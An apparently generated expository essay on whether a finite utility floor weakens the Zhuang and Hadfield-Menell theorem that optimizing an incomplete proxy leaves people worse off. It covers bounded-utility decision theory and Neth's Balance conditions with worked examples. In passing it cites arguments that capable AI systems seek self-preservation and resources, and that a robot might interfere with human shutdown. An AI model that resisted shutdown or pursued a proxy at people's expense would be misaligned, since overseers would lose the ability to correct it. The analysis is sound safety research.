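# Whether a finite worst-case loss weakens the argument for AI risk

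## The theorem that an incomplete objective can be arbitrarily costly

Developers usually give an AI system an objective, a score that the system works to raise. The score seldom covers everything they care about. A video service, for example, can count clicks but cannot measure whether the videos did viewers any good. AI safety researchers argue that if a system optimizes an incomplete objective hard enough, it will push whatever the objective leaves out to an extreme, with catastrophic results that people cannot reverse.

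In decision theory, a utility function gives every state of the world a number, higher for better states. *True utility* scores states by how good they are for the people an AI ought to serve. The *proxy* is the objective that the AI actually optimizes instead. An *omitted attribute* is a feature of the world that true utility depends on but the proxy leaves out.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a well-known mathematical version of the argument. It proves that, under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually leaves people arbitrarily worse off. The loss can be arbitrarily large only if true utility can fall without limit. If true utility is *bounded below*, it has a *utility floor*, a lowest value that it can take or approach. The loss then cannot exceed the drop to that floor from the *status quo*, the state of the world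 before the AI begins to optimize. How much this limit matters depends on what role the theorem plays in the argument for catastrophe.

### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the argument makes four claims:

1. Designers cannot write down everything they care about, so the objective they give an AI is incomplete.
2. Strong optimization of an incomplete objective pushes omitted attributes to extremes.
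3. Some omitted attributes matter so much that the resulting state is disastrous.
4. Nobody can undo the disaster afterwards.

The easiest of these to accept is that objectives are incomplete. *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical study of the Berkeley model, gives the everyday examples of measuring test scores when we care about education and GDP when we care about welfare. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare the designer to people drafting a contract. Economists have long known that contracts leave out contingencies because drafting is costly, enforcement is hard and the parties make mistakes. Anyone who tries to specify a goal for a machine faces the same problems.

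The classic statement of the second claim is Stuart Russell's 2014 comment on Edge.org, *Of myths and moonshine*. Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n. He wrote that such a system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and that if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

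The reasoning behind Russell's remark is that a system doesn't lower its score by changing a variable its objective omits. If the change frees even a little of something that raises the score, the system gains by making it, and nothing in the objective limits how far the change goes. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, connects the remark with the fundamental theorem of linear programming. By that theorem, if a linear objective has a best value under linear constraints, and the permitted region has corners, at least one corner attains that value.

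Russell wrote "often", though, and *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that the remark isn't obviously true. It is likely to hold when the system maximizes or minimizes its k variables to values that would never arise naturally. It might not hold if the system only has to bring them to some plausible level. So the second claim needs conditions, and supplying them is part of the value of a formal model.

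In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already argued for the third claim. He wrote that human value has many dimensions, and that for several of them, losing that dimension alone would make the future worthless. He did not claim this about every dimension. His main example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values except the desire not to do the same thing over and over would find one highly optimized experience and replay it until the end of time. In another example, a mind keeps the feelings people enjoy but drops the idea that those feelings should be about something, so it feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either.

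Russell and Yudkowsky give different reasons to doubt that the loss would be reversed. Russell noted that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. He added that a capable decision maker connected to the world's infrastructure can have an irreversible impact. Yudkowsky argued that valuable things come about because somebody who values them acts to create them, so if the minds that hold those values disappear, nothing will remain that would try to bring the values back.

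A utility floor affects only the third of the four claims. The early versions of that claim are modest. Russell's phrase is "highly undesirable", and Yudkowsky describes a dull, pointless future containing almost nothing of worth. Neither version requires utility to be unbounded below, and the idea that the loss exceeds every limit was introduced with the theorem.

### A world with scarce resources

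Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a state of the world, s, as a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. True utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, so raising one attribute while holding the others fixed always raises U.

Scarcity and physical minimums limit which states are possible. A constraint function C, also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, measures the resources a state uses, and a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Once C(s) = 0, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute i also has an *attribute floor* b_i, the lowest level it can physically reach.

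The human in the model cannot change the world directly and has to work through a robot, which represents any AI agent. The human chooses J of the L attributes, where J is smaller than L, and gives the robot a proxy that depends only on those J. Starting from the status quo, the robot moves the world continuously through feasible states. It brings the proxy arbitrarily close to its upper limit over those states, or raises it indefinitely if there is no limit. The model contains no other assumption about the route. The robot takes no account of true utility, so it is not trying to reduce it.

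Theorem 1 gives conditions under which the outcome Russell said would "often" happen always happens. If the robot's path settles to a final state, and the proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in its J attributes, then every omitted attribute ends exactly at its lower bound.

Suppose the robot has settled in a state with the highest available proxy score, but some omitted attribute is still above its floor. Since every attribute uses up resources, lowering this one slightly would free some, and the robot could use them to slightly increase one of the proxy's attributes. The new state would be feasible and score higher on the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that the robot had already reached the highest score. Every omitted attribute must therefore be at its floor when the robot settles.

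This proof requires both of the conditions sought in the Alignment Forum post. The attributes must compete for a shared resource, and the proxy must always assign more reward to more of what it measures. If the robot only had to bring revenue to some target level, it would have no use for freed resources after reaching that level, and the proof would fail.

Theorem 1 does not establish that anything bad has happened. The outcome, in the paper's words, "may not even be suboptimal", since people might gladly trade away an attribute that the objective omits.

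### The recommendation system, with numbers

The paper's example is a system that chooses content for users. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality (such as meaningful interactions), content diversity and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

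The endpoints follow from arithmetic. The best split for people is 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of its two attributes, the robot's best split is about 7.07 of each and none of the other two. The first row of the table is an invented starting point, chosen to fit the paper's description of a site that begins with high diversity and well-being.

| State | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
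|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible status quo | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best for the proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

On a path through these three states, the proxy rises throughout, while true utility climbs from 16 to 20 and then drops below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the same pattern for every choice of two attributes. The final total would be 17.3 with three attributes in the proxy and 10 with only one.

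They explain the turn with a quantity they call sensitivity, which is how much true utity changes per unit of resource used on an attribute, or ∂U/∂s_i divided by ∂C/∂s_i. Here it equals 1/(2s_i), so an attribute matters more when there is less of it. At the starting point, moving resources from diversity (at 6) to revenue (at 2) adds three times as much utility as it removes. When revenue has reached 7 and diversity has fallen to 1, the same trade removes seven times as much utility as it adds, but the robot still makes it.

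The loss so far is about 6 points from an ideal of 20, which is not catastrophic. Lowering the attribute floors would not increase it. A negative number has a positive square, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, and the robot has no reason to do it. The model assumes a strictly increasing constraint, but the example satisfies this only for attributes at or above zero. It therefore shows that true utility can rise and then fall, but not that it can fall without limit.

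The size of the loss also depends a good deal on true utility being a sum here, so that plenty of revenue can make up for missing diversity. Yudkowsky's examples don't allow such compensation. If true utility were the product of the four attributes instead, it would be 625 at the best point for people and zero at the robot's. (This departs slightly from the model, because a product isn't strictly increasing once one factor is zero.) The same physical outcome can therefore mean losing less than a third of the available value or all of it, depending on how the attributes combine.

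### How the loss becomes arbitrarily large

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimization *u-costly*, for some level of utility u, if true utility ends at or below u on every path along which the robot drives the proxy to its highest attainable value. (If the proxy keeps returning near that value without settling, true utility must keep falling to u or arbitrarily close to it.) Suppose a condition called compactness holds. Then for every level u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is a threshold B such that optimization is u-costly if the floor b_k lies below B. Conversely, if this guarantee holds for all such u, proxies and omitted attributes, then so does compactness.

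The thresholds are easy to compute in a two-attribute example from Neth, where x is happiness, y is beauty, true utility is x + y, and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The robot's proxy is x alone. If beauty cannot go below 0, the robot ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, for a true utility of about 4.25. Lowering the floor lets the robot sacrifice more beauty, but happiness cannot pass about 4.32, because 2^4.32 is about 20. With beauty's floor at −100, true utility ends near −95.7. To guarantee a true utility of 0 or less, the floor must be below roughly −4.32, and to guarantee −1,000 or less, it must be below roughly −1,004.

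For any given level of badness, the theorem gives a threshold that depends on that level, the proxy, the chosen attribute and the other attributes' floors. It guarantees a loss that bad only if the chosen attribute's real floor is low enough to meet the threshold. The theorem therefore shows that the loss grows without limit across a family of worlds with lower and lower floors, but not that it exceeds every level in any single world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's statement that the robot's states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit" is stronger than the theorem for any world whose floors are fixed.

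*Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, names compactness as the key criterion. The published version, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), names two criteria, the second being that at least one omitted attribute must have a sufficiently low floor. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, wrote roughly that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily poorly if the space contains an arbitrarily poor area. A utility floor could keep that condition from being met.

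Theorem 2 requires that, for every u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a true utility of at least u is compact, setting aside the attribute floors. A set of states in this kind of space is compact if it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity, like a disk that includes its rim. This is a condition on true utility and scarcity together, because it means that if the world changes far enough in any direction, either resources run out or true utility falls below u.

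Neth also gives a case that fails the compactness condition. Let the constraint be x + y ≤ 5 and true utility be x + 2y. One can lower x forever and raise y by half as much without changing true utility, so the set is unbounded. A robot that maximizes y drives x to its floor, as Theorem 1 predicts, but this raises true utility to its maximum. Compactness excludes such cases, in which gains in one attribute can make up for losses in another indefinitely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a sufficient condition with three parts: sensitivity to an attribute never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, utility and resource use are each a sum of separate contributions from the attributes, and an extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

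Given compactness, the proof resembles that of Theorem 1. Fix u and consider the feasible states with true utility at least u, ignoring the floor of the omitted attribute k. If this set is empty, every feasible state is already worse than u and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, because the set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. From that state, lower k slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. If the floor of k is low enough to allow this change, the new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than every state with true utility at least u. Any robot that reaches the highest feasible proxy score, whatever its algorithm, therefore ends with true utility below u.

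The theorem depends on the human choosing one proxy and never intervening again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot can hold the omitted attributes at their starting levels, the human can define the proxy as true utility with those attributes fixed at those levels, and every gain on the proxy is then a gain in true utility. They also consider a human who steps in at regular intervals to replace the proxy or switch the robot off. If the robot may waste resources, it could greatly reduce an omitted attribute for a tiny improvement on the proxy, so the best outcome the human can guarantee is to gain nothing by switching it off at once. If it wastes nothing and moves slowly, the human can keep choosing the attributes with the highest sensitivity and make steady progress. All of these results assume that the robot doesn't interfere with the human's ability to step in, which contradicts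 the fourth claim of the argument.

### Three things that can have a bound

The word "bounded" can attach to three different objects here, and it's easy to slide from one to another.

An attribute can have a bounded range. Content diversity, for example, cannot fall below zero. The b_i in the model represent limits of this kind. These limits are facts about the physical world, and Theorem 2 depends on how low they are.

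A lower bound on true utility limits how bad things can get for people. If every attribute has a floor and true utility increases in each attribute, no feasible state can score lower than U(b_1, …, b_L), the utility when every attribute is at its floor. Each individual world in the model therefore has a lower bound on utility over its feasible states, though it may be very low. True utility can also be bounded below because of its own shape. For example, if it is an S-shaped function of x + y that runs between 0 and 1, it stays above 0 however far happiness and beauty fall. Neth points out that a function of this sort violates compactness, so Theorem 2 does not cover it.

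Finally, the AI's own objective can be bounded, for instance by a maximum score. Whether this would make the AI safer is a separate question from whether a finite worst-case loss weakens the case for AI risk, which concerns attributes and true utility. A bound on the proxy does not by itself change anything in the two theorems, because all that matters about the proxy there is how it ranks states. If Neth's robot maximized an S-shaped function of x instead of x itself, its score could never reach 1, but it would still drive beauty to its minimum.

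## The case that a finite worst case weakens the argument

A sceptic about AI risk can accept Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorems 1 and 2 and still doubt that they support a conclusion about catastrophe. On this view, Theorem 2's alarming result depends on the assumption that true utility can fall without limit. Human values probably don't fit that assumption, and anyone who gives it up has to show separately how bad the outcome would be.

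Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. The complete version is a reconstruction from points made by a peer reviewer, a philosopher who wanted to repair the theorem, and decision theorists who mostly weren't writing about AI. It would be wrong to credit any of them with its conclusion.

### What the theorem assumes

The NeurIPS reviewer who tied arbitrarily poor performance to an arbitrarily poor area of the space also restated each of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results in plain words. The restatement of Theorem 2 was roughly that moving the world arbitrarily far must lower utility arbitrarily, unless one can move it that far without lowering utility arbitrarily, which is close to a tautology. The reviewer worried that a hasty reader would "infer that more is happening than really is", and thought that the results depended heavily on the assumption of strict increase in every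 attribute.

The summary is slightly unfair, because a terrible region isn't sufficient for a terrible outcome. In the example where true utility is x + 2y, the space also contains arbitrarily bad states if the attribute floors are low enough, yet a robot that maximizes y still ends up at the best state available. The theorem adds conditions under which every incomplete proxy does lead to a terrible outcome. But a terrible region is still necessary, which is the part the sceptic needs. The reviewer did not oppose the project, and after the authors agreed to simplify the model, raised the paper's score to 7 and called the thought experiment important.

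Neth points out that Theorem 2 guarantees a loss only if some attribute's floor is low enough, and in a given world it might not be. With beauty's floor at 0, the happiness-maximizing robot in his example ends with true utility at about 4.25. If the world started with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, for a true utility of 4, people end up slightly better off than before, even though compactness holds and the robot has eliminated everything the proxy left out. Neth attributes this outcome to the lower bound on beauty.

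But if the world had started with 3 units of each, the same robot would have lowered people's utility by about 1.75 units. And if beauty's floor were slightly lower, below about −0.26, even people who started with 2 units of each would have lost utility. Whether proxy optimization does harm in this example therefore depends on the starting point and the floor, and the theorem doesn't specify either one.

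Neth's other objection is that compactness excludes every utility function that is bounded below. He supposes that true utility never falls below some number m. Compactness has to hold at every level of utility, including m, so the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have true utility of at least m must form a compact set. But every state has true utility of at least m, so this set contains all the states that satisfy the resource constraint.

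That set cannot be compact. Lowering an attribute only frees resources, so from any state in the set one can lower an attribute by any amount and remain inside. The set is therefore unbounded, and Theorem 2 does not apply. (Attribute floors would prevent this, but the compactness condition does not take them into account.) Neth calls the requirement "strong and implausible", since a proxy can surely serve people badly even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

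The sceptic can point to a finite worst case however a defender of the theorem describes human values. The defender could reply that true utility needs no limit of its own. If it is simply x + y, compactness can hold and the attribute floors might be very low, but those floors still make the loss finite in any particular world.

The phrase "arbitrarily bad" also depends on the numbers attached to the states, which the robot does not affect. For example, x + y and an S-shaped function of x + y put all states in the same order. A robot with a given proxy behaves identically in both cases, and people end up with the same happiness and the same beauty. Yet only the first function can satisfy compactness.

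In decision theory, utility numbers get their meaning from choices under risk. If state A is ten times as far below the status quo as state B, then people should be indifferent between B for certain and a 10% chance of A with the status quo otherwise. So if true utility has no floor, then for any probability, however small, some possible outcome is so bad that this chance of it is worse than a certain, moderate misfortune. Many decision theorists doubt that anyone can consistently have such preferences.

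### Whether consistent preferences need a floor

Their doubts go back to the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. In *Infinite Prospects*, the philosophers Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs (2020) imagine a player, Lin, for whom two dollars are always worth exactly twice as much as one. If the game stops after at most n tosses, its expected value is n dollars, because each toss contributes a dollar (half of $2, a quarter of $4, and so on). The unlimited game is better than every shortened version, so Lin has to value it above any finite sum. But it is certain to pay a finite sum, so she also has to value it below anything worth more than all finite sums, which leaves no right price for the game.

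Lin faces a worse problem when she owns a ticket and a stranger across town offers to swap it for a ticket to a second, separate game, plus $100. The ride there costs $50, so she thinks the trip is worthwhile and goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Her own game is still undecided, which makes her ticket worth more to her than any finite amount, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had paid, so following her preferences at each step guaranteed her a worse result than staying at home.

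Russell and Isaacs trace this to a violation of what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Roughly, if you would prefer one option to another whatever the answer to some question, you should prefer it before you learn the answer, even if the list of possible answers is infinite. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, made the version for finite lists a central axiom. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting Savage's version support the infinite one just as well.

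Lin's troubles concern prizes, whereas a utility floor concerns losses, but the game can also be reversed. If the coin determines a loss of 2, 4, 8 and so on, a person with no utility floor will regard the gamble as worse than every loss it could produce.

Russell and Isaacs don't present this as a standard argument for bounded utility, and they say that their principle is compatible with infinite utilities. It counts against a scale on which finite values grow without limit. The view that one particular outcome is infinitely bad, so that any chance of it is worse than any finite loss, needs a separate answer.

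In *Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage set out axioms for a person's preferences among possible acts and derived the person's probabilities and utilities from those preferences alone. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker 1993) recounts that Savage and Peter Fishburn later discovered that the axioms force utility to be bounded, which Savage had not foreseen. Kenneth Arrow found the same for a similar set of axioms. This result helps the sceptic because it implies that anyone who satisfies the axioms has a utility floor, without requiring any premise about what people value.

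One can avoid the result by changing an axiom, which is less convenient for this case. Wakker blames completeness, the requirement that a person be able to rank every pair of acts. Once utility is unbounded, some acts have unbounded expected utility, and he knew of no sensible way to rank them all. He relaxed completeness and kept Savage's other axioms, which allowed utility to be unbounded. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* (1986) had already taken a similar approach. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, gave axioms that restrict attention to gambles with finite expected utility and allow utility to be unbounded. The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the other classic foundation for expected utility, never imposed a bound. As *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* explains, the difficulty in their framework begins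 with gambles that have infinitely many outcomes.

*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022), shows how much these escapes require us to give up. His simplest proof does not assume that preferences are complete or transitive, or even that a utility function exists. He states it for better and better outcomes, but it also works for worse and worse ones. The disaster version starts with a neutral outcome and an endless list of disasters D1, D2, D3 and so on, each more than twice as bad as the one before. This means that a person would rather suffer any disaster on the list for certain than face an even chance of the next disaster or the neutral outcome.

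Now consider a lottery with a 1/2 chance of the neutral outcome, a 1/4 chance of D1, a 1/8 chance of D2, and so on. One can reach exactly the same probabilities by a different route:

| Chance | Original lottery | Same lottery, regrouped |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Neutral | Even chance of neutral or D1 |
| 1/4 | D1 | Even chance of neutral or D2 |
| 1/8 | D2 | Even chance of neutral or D3 |
| … | … | … |

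In every row, the person prefers the original to the regrouped version. The person must then prefer the original lottery as a whole, by a principle that Christiano calls dominance. But the two columns describe the same lottery, so the person prefers that lottery to itself.

If outcomes can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, a weaker principle is enough for a contradiction. Suppose a lottery has outcomes with utilities 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The first four contribute 0.5, −0.75, 1.125 and −1.69 to the expected value. Adding the contributions in pairs from the start makes every pair negative, so the lottery looks worse than nothing. But if the first is set aside and the rest are paired, every part is positive and the same lottery looks better than nothing.

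Christiano considers several ways to avoid the contradictions. One can declare infinitely good prospects incomparable, but then one has no reason to prefer a prospect in which every good outcome is twice as likely. One can ignore small probabilities, which he finds bizarre. One can let utility be unbounded in only one direction, so that things can get arbitrarily bad but not arbitrarily good. This avoids the second contradiction but not the first, and he doesn't find the asymmetry appealing. He says giving up unbounded utility is by far the easiest option, but adds that utilities describe our preferences and it isn't clear that we get to reject them.

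These results show that a person with no utility floor will run into trouble over certain gambles, but the sceptic can't infer from this that the person's values have a floor. Someone may think that each additional victim of torture makes the world worse by the same amount, however many there are already. That person could keep the belief and admit to having no coherent ranking of some infinite lotteries. *Utility need not be bounded* defends roughly this position, revising Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utilities and the better-behaved infinite games.

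A commenter on Christiano's post argued that unbounded utilities are harmless as long as extreme outcomes are sufficiently unlikely. For example, if the probability of a loss of 2ⁿ shrinks like 1/4ⁿ, the expected loss is finite. Christiano replied that his actual beliefs don't make extreme outcomes that unlikely. When he considers quantities such as the expected number of happy people, the sum diverges as it does in the St Petersburg game. If he is right about his own beliefs, and if other people's are similar, then ordinary beliefs give rise to gambles with divergent expectations, and the case for a floor is considerably stronger.

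### Limits set by physics

Physics might limit how bad an outcome can be, even without any axioms of preference. Another commenter on Christiano's post proposed multiplying the greatest density at which matter can store data by the volume of space and time we can still affect before the heat death of the universe. If the product is finite, there are only finitely many possible outcomes, so one of them must be the worst.

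The worst case can be finite even if there are infinitely many possible outcomes. By the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a closed, bounded set has a highest and a lowest value. The feasible states form such a set if attributes have floors and scarcity limits how high they can go. Neth uses the theorem to show that a robot's proxy has a maximum, and it also implies that true utility has a minimum.

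The extreme value theorem also covers things that people want less of, such as suffering, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes that more of every attribute is better. A finite stock of matter and energy can sustain only a finite amount of suffering, even though the concept of suffering doesn't imply a maximum.

However, a floor set by physics could be extremely low, and its level could be uncertain. One participant in the same discussion asked why the possibility of an unimaginably large universe doesn't dominate all our decisions, and said the reason didn't seem to be that we are certain the universe is smaller. Each universe a person considers possible might have its own floor even if there is no lowest floor among them, as in Theorem 2, where the loss is bounded in each world but not across the family of worlds. Physical limits therefore settle the matter only for someone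 who rules out ever larger universes or gives them so little probability that they contribute almost nothing.

### The size of the loss becomes a premise

If the sceptic is right and true utility has a floor, this makes a practical difference when someone must decide whether to deploy an AI with an incomplete objective. Suppose deployment brings a gain of 1 if things go well and a loss of M if they go badly, and the probability of the bad result is p. Expected utility favours deployment only if 1 − p is greater than p × M.

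If M can be as large as one likes, nobody needs to estimate p. Even at a one-in-a-million chance of failure, a loss of more than about a million is enough to rule out deployment. As long as failure had any chance at all, the objective's incompleteness would be a sufficient reason to reject it. This reasoning fails if the utility floor lies 99 units below the status quo. Deployment is then worthwhile whenever the probability of failure is under 1%, even if every failure reaches the floor, and the threshold is higher if failures stop short of it.

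So the person arguing for catastrophe has to estimate how far the omitted attributes could fall in the actual world and how much people would mind, or at least give reasons for thinking that both amounts are large. In the recommendation system, optimization pushed two of the four attributes to their floors, as Theorem 1 predicts, and true utility fell from 16 to 14.1. A company might reasonably accept some chance of that loss in return for a better product. Nobody would accept the same chance of human extinction, but the theorem does not distinguish between the two cases.

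Proving that a catastrophic proxy exists does not help either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that however small the permitted mismatch between a proxy and human values, some proxy within that margin is catastrophic. But the paper describes the proxy it constructs as "not particularly natural", and predicts that the most natural proxies will be well aligned with humanity when the permitted mismatch is small. A designer would have to be unlucky, or face an adversary, to end up with the constructed proxy. This supports the sceptic's demand for an argument about the objectives that people actually give to AI systems.

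One could try to avoid the question of size by looking only at the worst case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reason this way when they advise switching off a wasteful robot at once.

The advice to switch the system off doesn't depend on an unlimited loss. Switching off yields 0, and anyone who judges options only by their worst case will choose 0 over a possible loss of any size. But this rule is too cautious, since it would also forbid crossing a road for anything less than a matter of life and death. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result "unsatisfying and unsurprising". They recommend that people keep revising an objective as they see what the system does, and they don't conclude that people should never use incomplete objectives.

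Much of the sceptic's material comes from Neth's objections, but Neth does not think that AI risk is small. He uses the objections to replace compactness with conditions that a utility function with a floor can satisfy. He also argues that proxy failure should be a particular worry with AI, because developers train these systems with a lot of optimization pressure, which makes failure more likely, and because a system deployed across the whole planet can do far more harm than one person pursuing a bad metric.

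## The case that the argument survives with a lowest value

People who find the argument for catastrophe convincing can accept that Theorem 2 as published excludes every utility function with a lowest value, and that no loss in any actual world is unlimited. But to be worth preventing, an outcome only has to be far worse than the status quo, not arbitrarily bad, and the lowest value on a utility scale can be far below the value of the status quo.

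Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state their result more modestly in a caption, where they write that giving a robot one fixed proxy reliably makes the human lose utility compared with the initial state. The early versions of the argument by Russell and Yudkowsky needed no more than this.

Later papers disagree about how bad an outcome must be to count as catastrophic. Several of them study Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the law's effect catastrophic when the expected value of the true goal falls towards minus infinity. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, call the effect "strong" when optimizing the proxy takes the expected goal to its minimum, whatever that minimum is. *Consequentialist Objectives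 and Catastrophe* (2026) compares performance with its contemporary level, and *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* allows any level above the worst to be the threshold for a partial catastrophe. Only the definition in *Take Goodhart Seriously* requires a goal whose value can fall without limit.

### Theorem 2, one level at a time

A utility floor makes the compactness condition fail at the floor itself, but the condition can still hold at every level above it.

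Neth's S-shaped version of his happiness-and-beauty example illustrates this. Resources still limit happiness x and beauty y by 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, but true utility is now σ(x + y), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). σ has a floor of 0 and equals one half when z is 0.

A state has a utility of at least 0.01 exactly when x + y is at least about −4.6. The resource constraint keeps both x and y below about 4.32, so neither can be lower than about −8.9 without pulling the sum below −4.6. These states therefore fit inside a finite region and form a compact set. The same reasoning works for any other utility level above 0.

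This is enough to preserve most of the theorem, because the published proof treats each utility level separately. To show that optimization brings true utility to u or lower, the proof uses compactness only at level u.

One can therefore run the proof at each level where compactness holds and skip the levels where it fails. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't state the resulting version, but it follows directly from their proof:

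*Suppose compactness holds at a particular level u. Then for every continuous, strictly increasing proxy that omits an attribute k, there is a threshold B such that optimization is u-costly if the floor of k lies below B.*

To conclude that people will end up worse off than they are now, one needs compactness at only one level, just below the status quo. If compactness holds at every level above the utility floor, one can choose u as close to that floor as one likes, and optimization then drives true utility as near to it as the attribute floors allow. In the S-shaped example, beauty's floor has to be below about −4.3 to guarantee a utility of 0.5 or less, below about −8.9 for 0.01 or less, and below about −11.2 for 0.001 or less.

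However, some utility functions with a floor fail the compactness condition at levels well above the floor. Suppose happiness (x) and beauty (y) contribute separately to true utility, each by a limited amount, so that true utility is σ(x) + σ(y). The floor is again 0. But a world with plenty of happiness can score about 0.987 however little beauty it contains, so compactness fails at every level below that. If the world starts with 3 units of each, true utility starts at about 1.91. A robot that maximizes happiness can then reduce true utility by a little under half, and lowering the minimum amount of beauty further makes almost no difference to the loss.

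If true utility is the product σ(x) × σ(y) instead, a severe enough lack of either attribute brings it close to 0, and compactness holds at every level above 0. The product is closer to Yudkowsky's view that losing one dimension of value can make the future worthless. Someone who thinks each good thing adds a limited amount to the total, and keeps its value when others are lost, should expect a smaller loss. Both views include a utility floor but differ on how values combine.

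### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

The level-by-level version has the same weakness as the original theorem, since it applies only when some attribute's floor is low enough. Neth's own repair drops compactness. He returns to Theorem 1, under which a robot that settles leaves every omitted attribute at its floor, and looks for conditions that make such a state bad.

The weaker of his two conditions, which he calls *Minimal Balance*, holds if every feasible state with the highest possible true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. The robot's final state has every omitted attribute at its floor, so it cannot be one of the best states, and people end up with less than they could have had.

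Neth supports this with an analogy to bargaining. Each attribute is like a person arguing for a share of fixed resources, and the best state is like the fair settlement. The proxy is like the settlement that some of the people would reach without the others. Minimal Balance is the modest requirement that the fair settlement give something to at least one of the absent people.

A world can fall short of the best possible one without being a disaster. If the world starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty and beauty's floor is 0, Minimal Balance holds, because the best state has about 3.32 of each. The robot still leaves people slightly better off than they were at the start.

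*Actual Balance* therefore compares states with the status quo. It holds if some omitted attribute k is above its floor in the status quo and every feasible state with k at its floor is worse than the status quo. By Theorem 1, a robot that settles leaves k at its floor, so people end up worse off than they started. This argument doesn't require compactness or unbounded utility.

Actual Balance also implies Minimal Balance. The best feasible state is at least as good as the status quo, so k cannot be at its floor in that state.

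Actual Balance allows trade-offs. In Neth's example, a university department that counts publications might do better research overall by publishing many more papers that are each slightly less significant. Actual Balance rules out only the extreme case, where the papers have as little significance as possible and no number of them could make up for it. He compares the condition to Chesterton's Fence, the advice not to remove a fence before finding out why somebody put it there. The present world is far from ideal, but it contains at least some of most things that matter.

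The argument from Actual Balance also requires weaker assumptions about true utility than Theorem 2 does. The proof of Theorem 1 requires the proxy and the resource constraint to be strictly increasing, but it doesn't use true utility. So true utility could reach its lowest value and stay there, for instance if every world without people had that value. This answers part of the NeurIPS reviewer's complaint that the results relied on strict increase in every attribute.

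### New numbers for the same states

Actual Balance concerns only whether certain states are better or worse than the status quo. It therefore still holds after any *order-preserving rescaling*, a change to the utility numbers that never alters which of two states has the higher one. The rescaling doesn't change the levels of the attributes either, so both halves of the condition remain true.

Neth proves that Minimal Balance survives an even wider range of changes: any that leave the same states at the top. Compactness is guaranteed to survive only changes that multiply all the numbers by a positive constant and add another constant. Applying an S-shaped function to x + y preserves the order but isn't such a change.

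The sceptic used the same rescaling to argue that "arbitrarily bad" depends partly on the numbers we assign to states. The defender can reply that if rescaling alone breaks the compactness condition, while the robot still produces the same world and that world keeps its place in the ranking, then breaking the condition doesn't make anyone safer.

The table shows true utility before and after a robot maximizes happiness, on both scales. Happiness ends at about 4.25 when beauty's floor is 0 and about 4.32 when the floor is −10.

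| Starting happiness and beauty | Beauty's floor | x + y | σ(x + y) | Result for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 6 → 4.25 | 0.998 → 0.986 | Worse |
| 3 and 3 | −10 | 6 → −5.7 | 0.998 → 0.003 | Worse |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 4 → 4.25 | 0.982 → 0.986 | Better |
| 2 and 2 | −10 | 4 → −5.7 | 0.982 → 0.003 | Worse |

The two scales always agree on whether people gain or lose. Actual Balance fails only when the world starts at 2 and 2 and beauty's floor is 0, because a world with no beauty can reach a total of 4.25, more than the starting total of 4. A world that starts at 3 and 3 is much easier to damage, and any floor below 2 is enough to do it.

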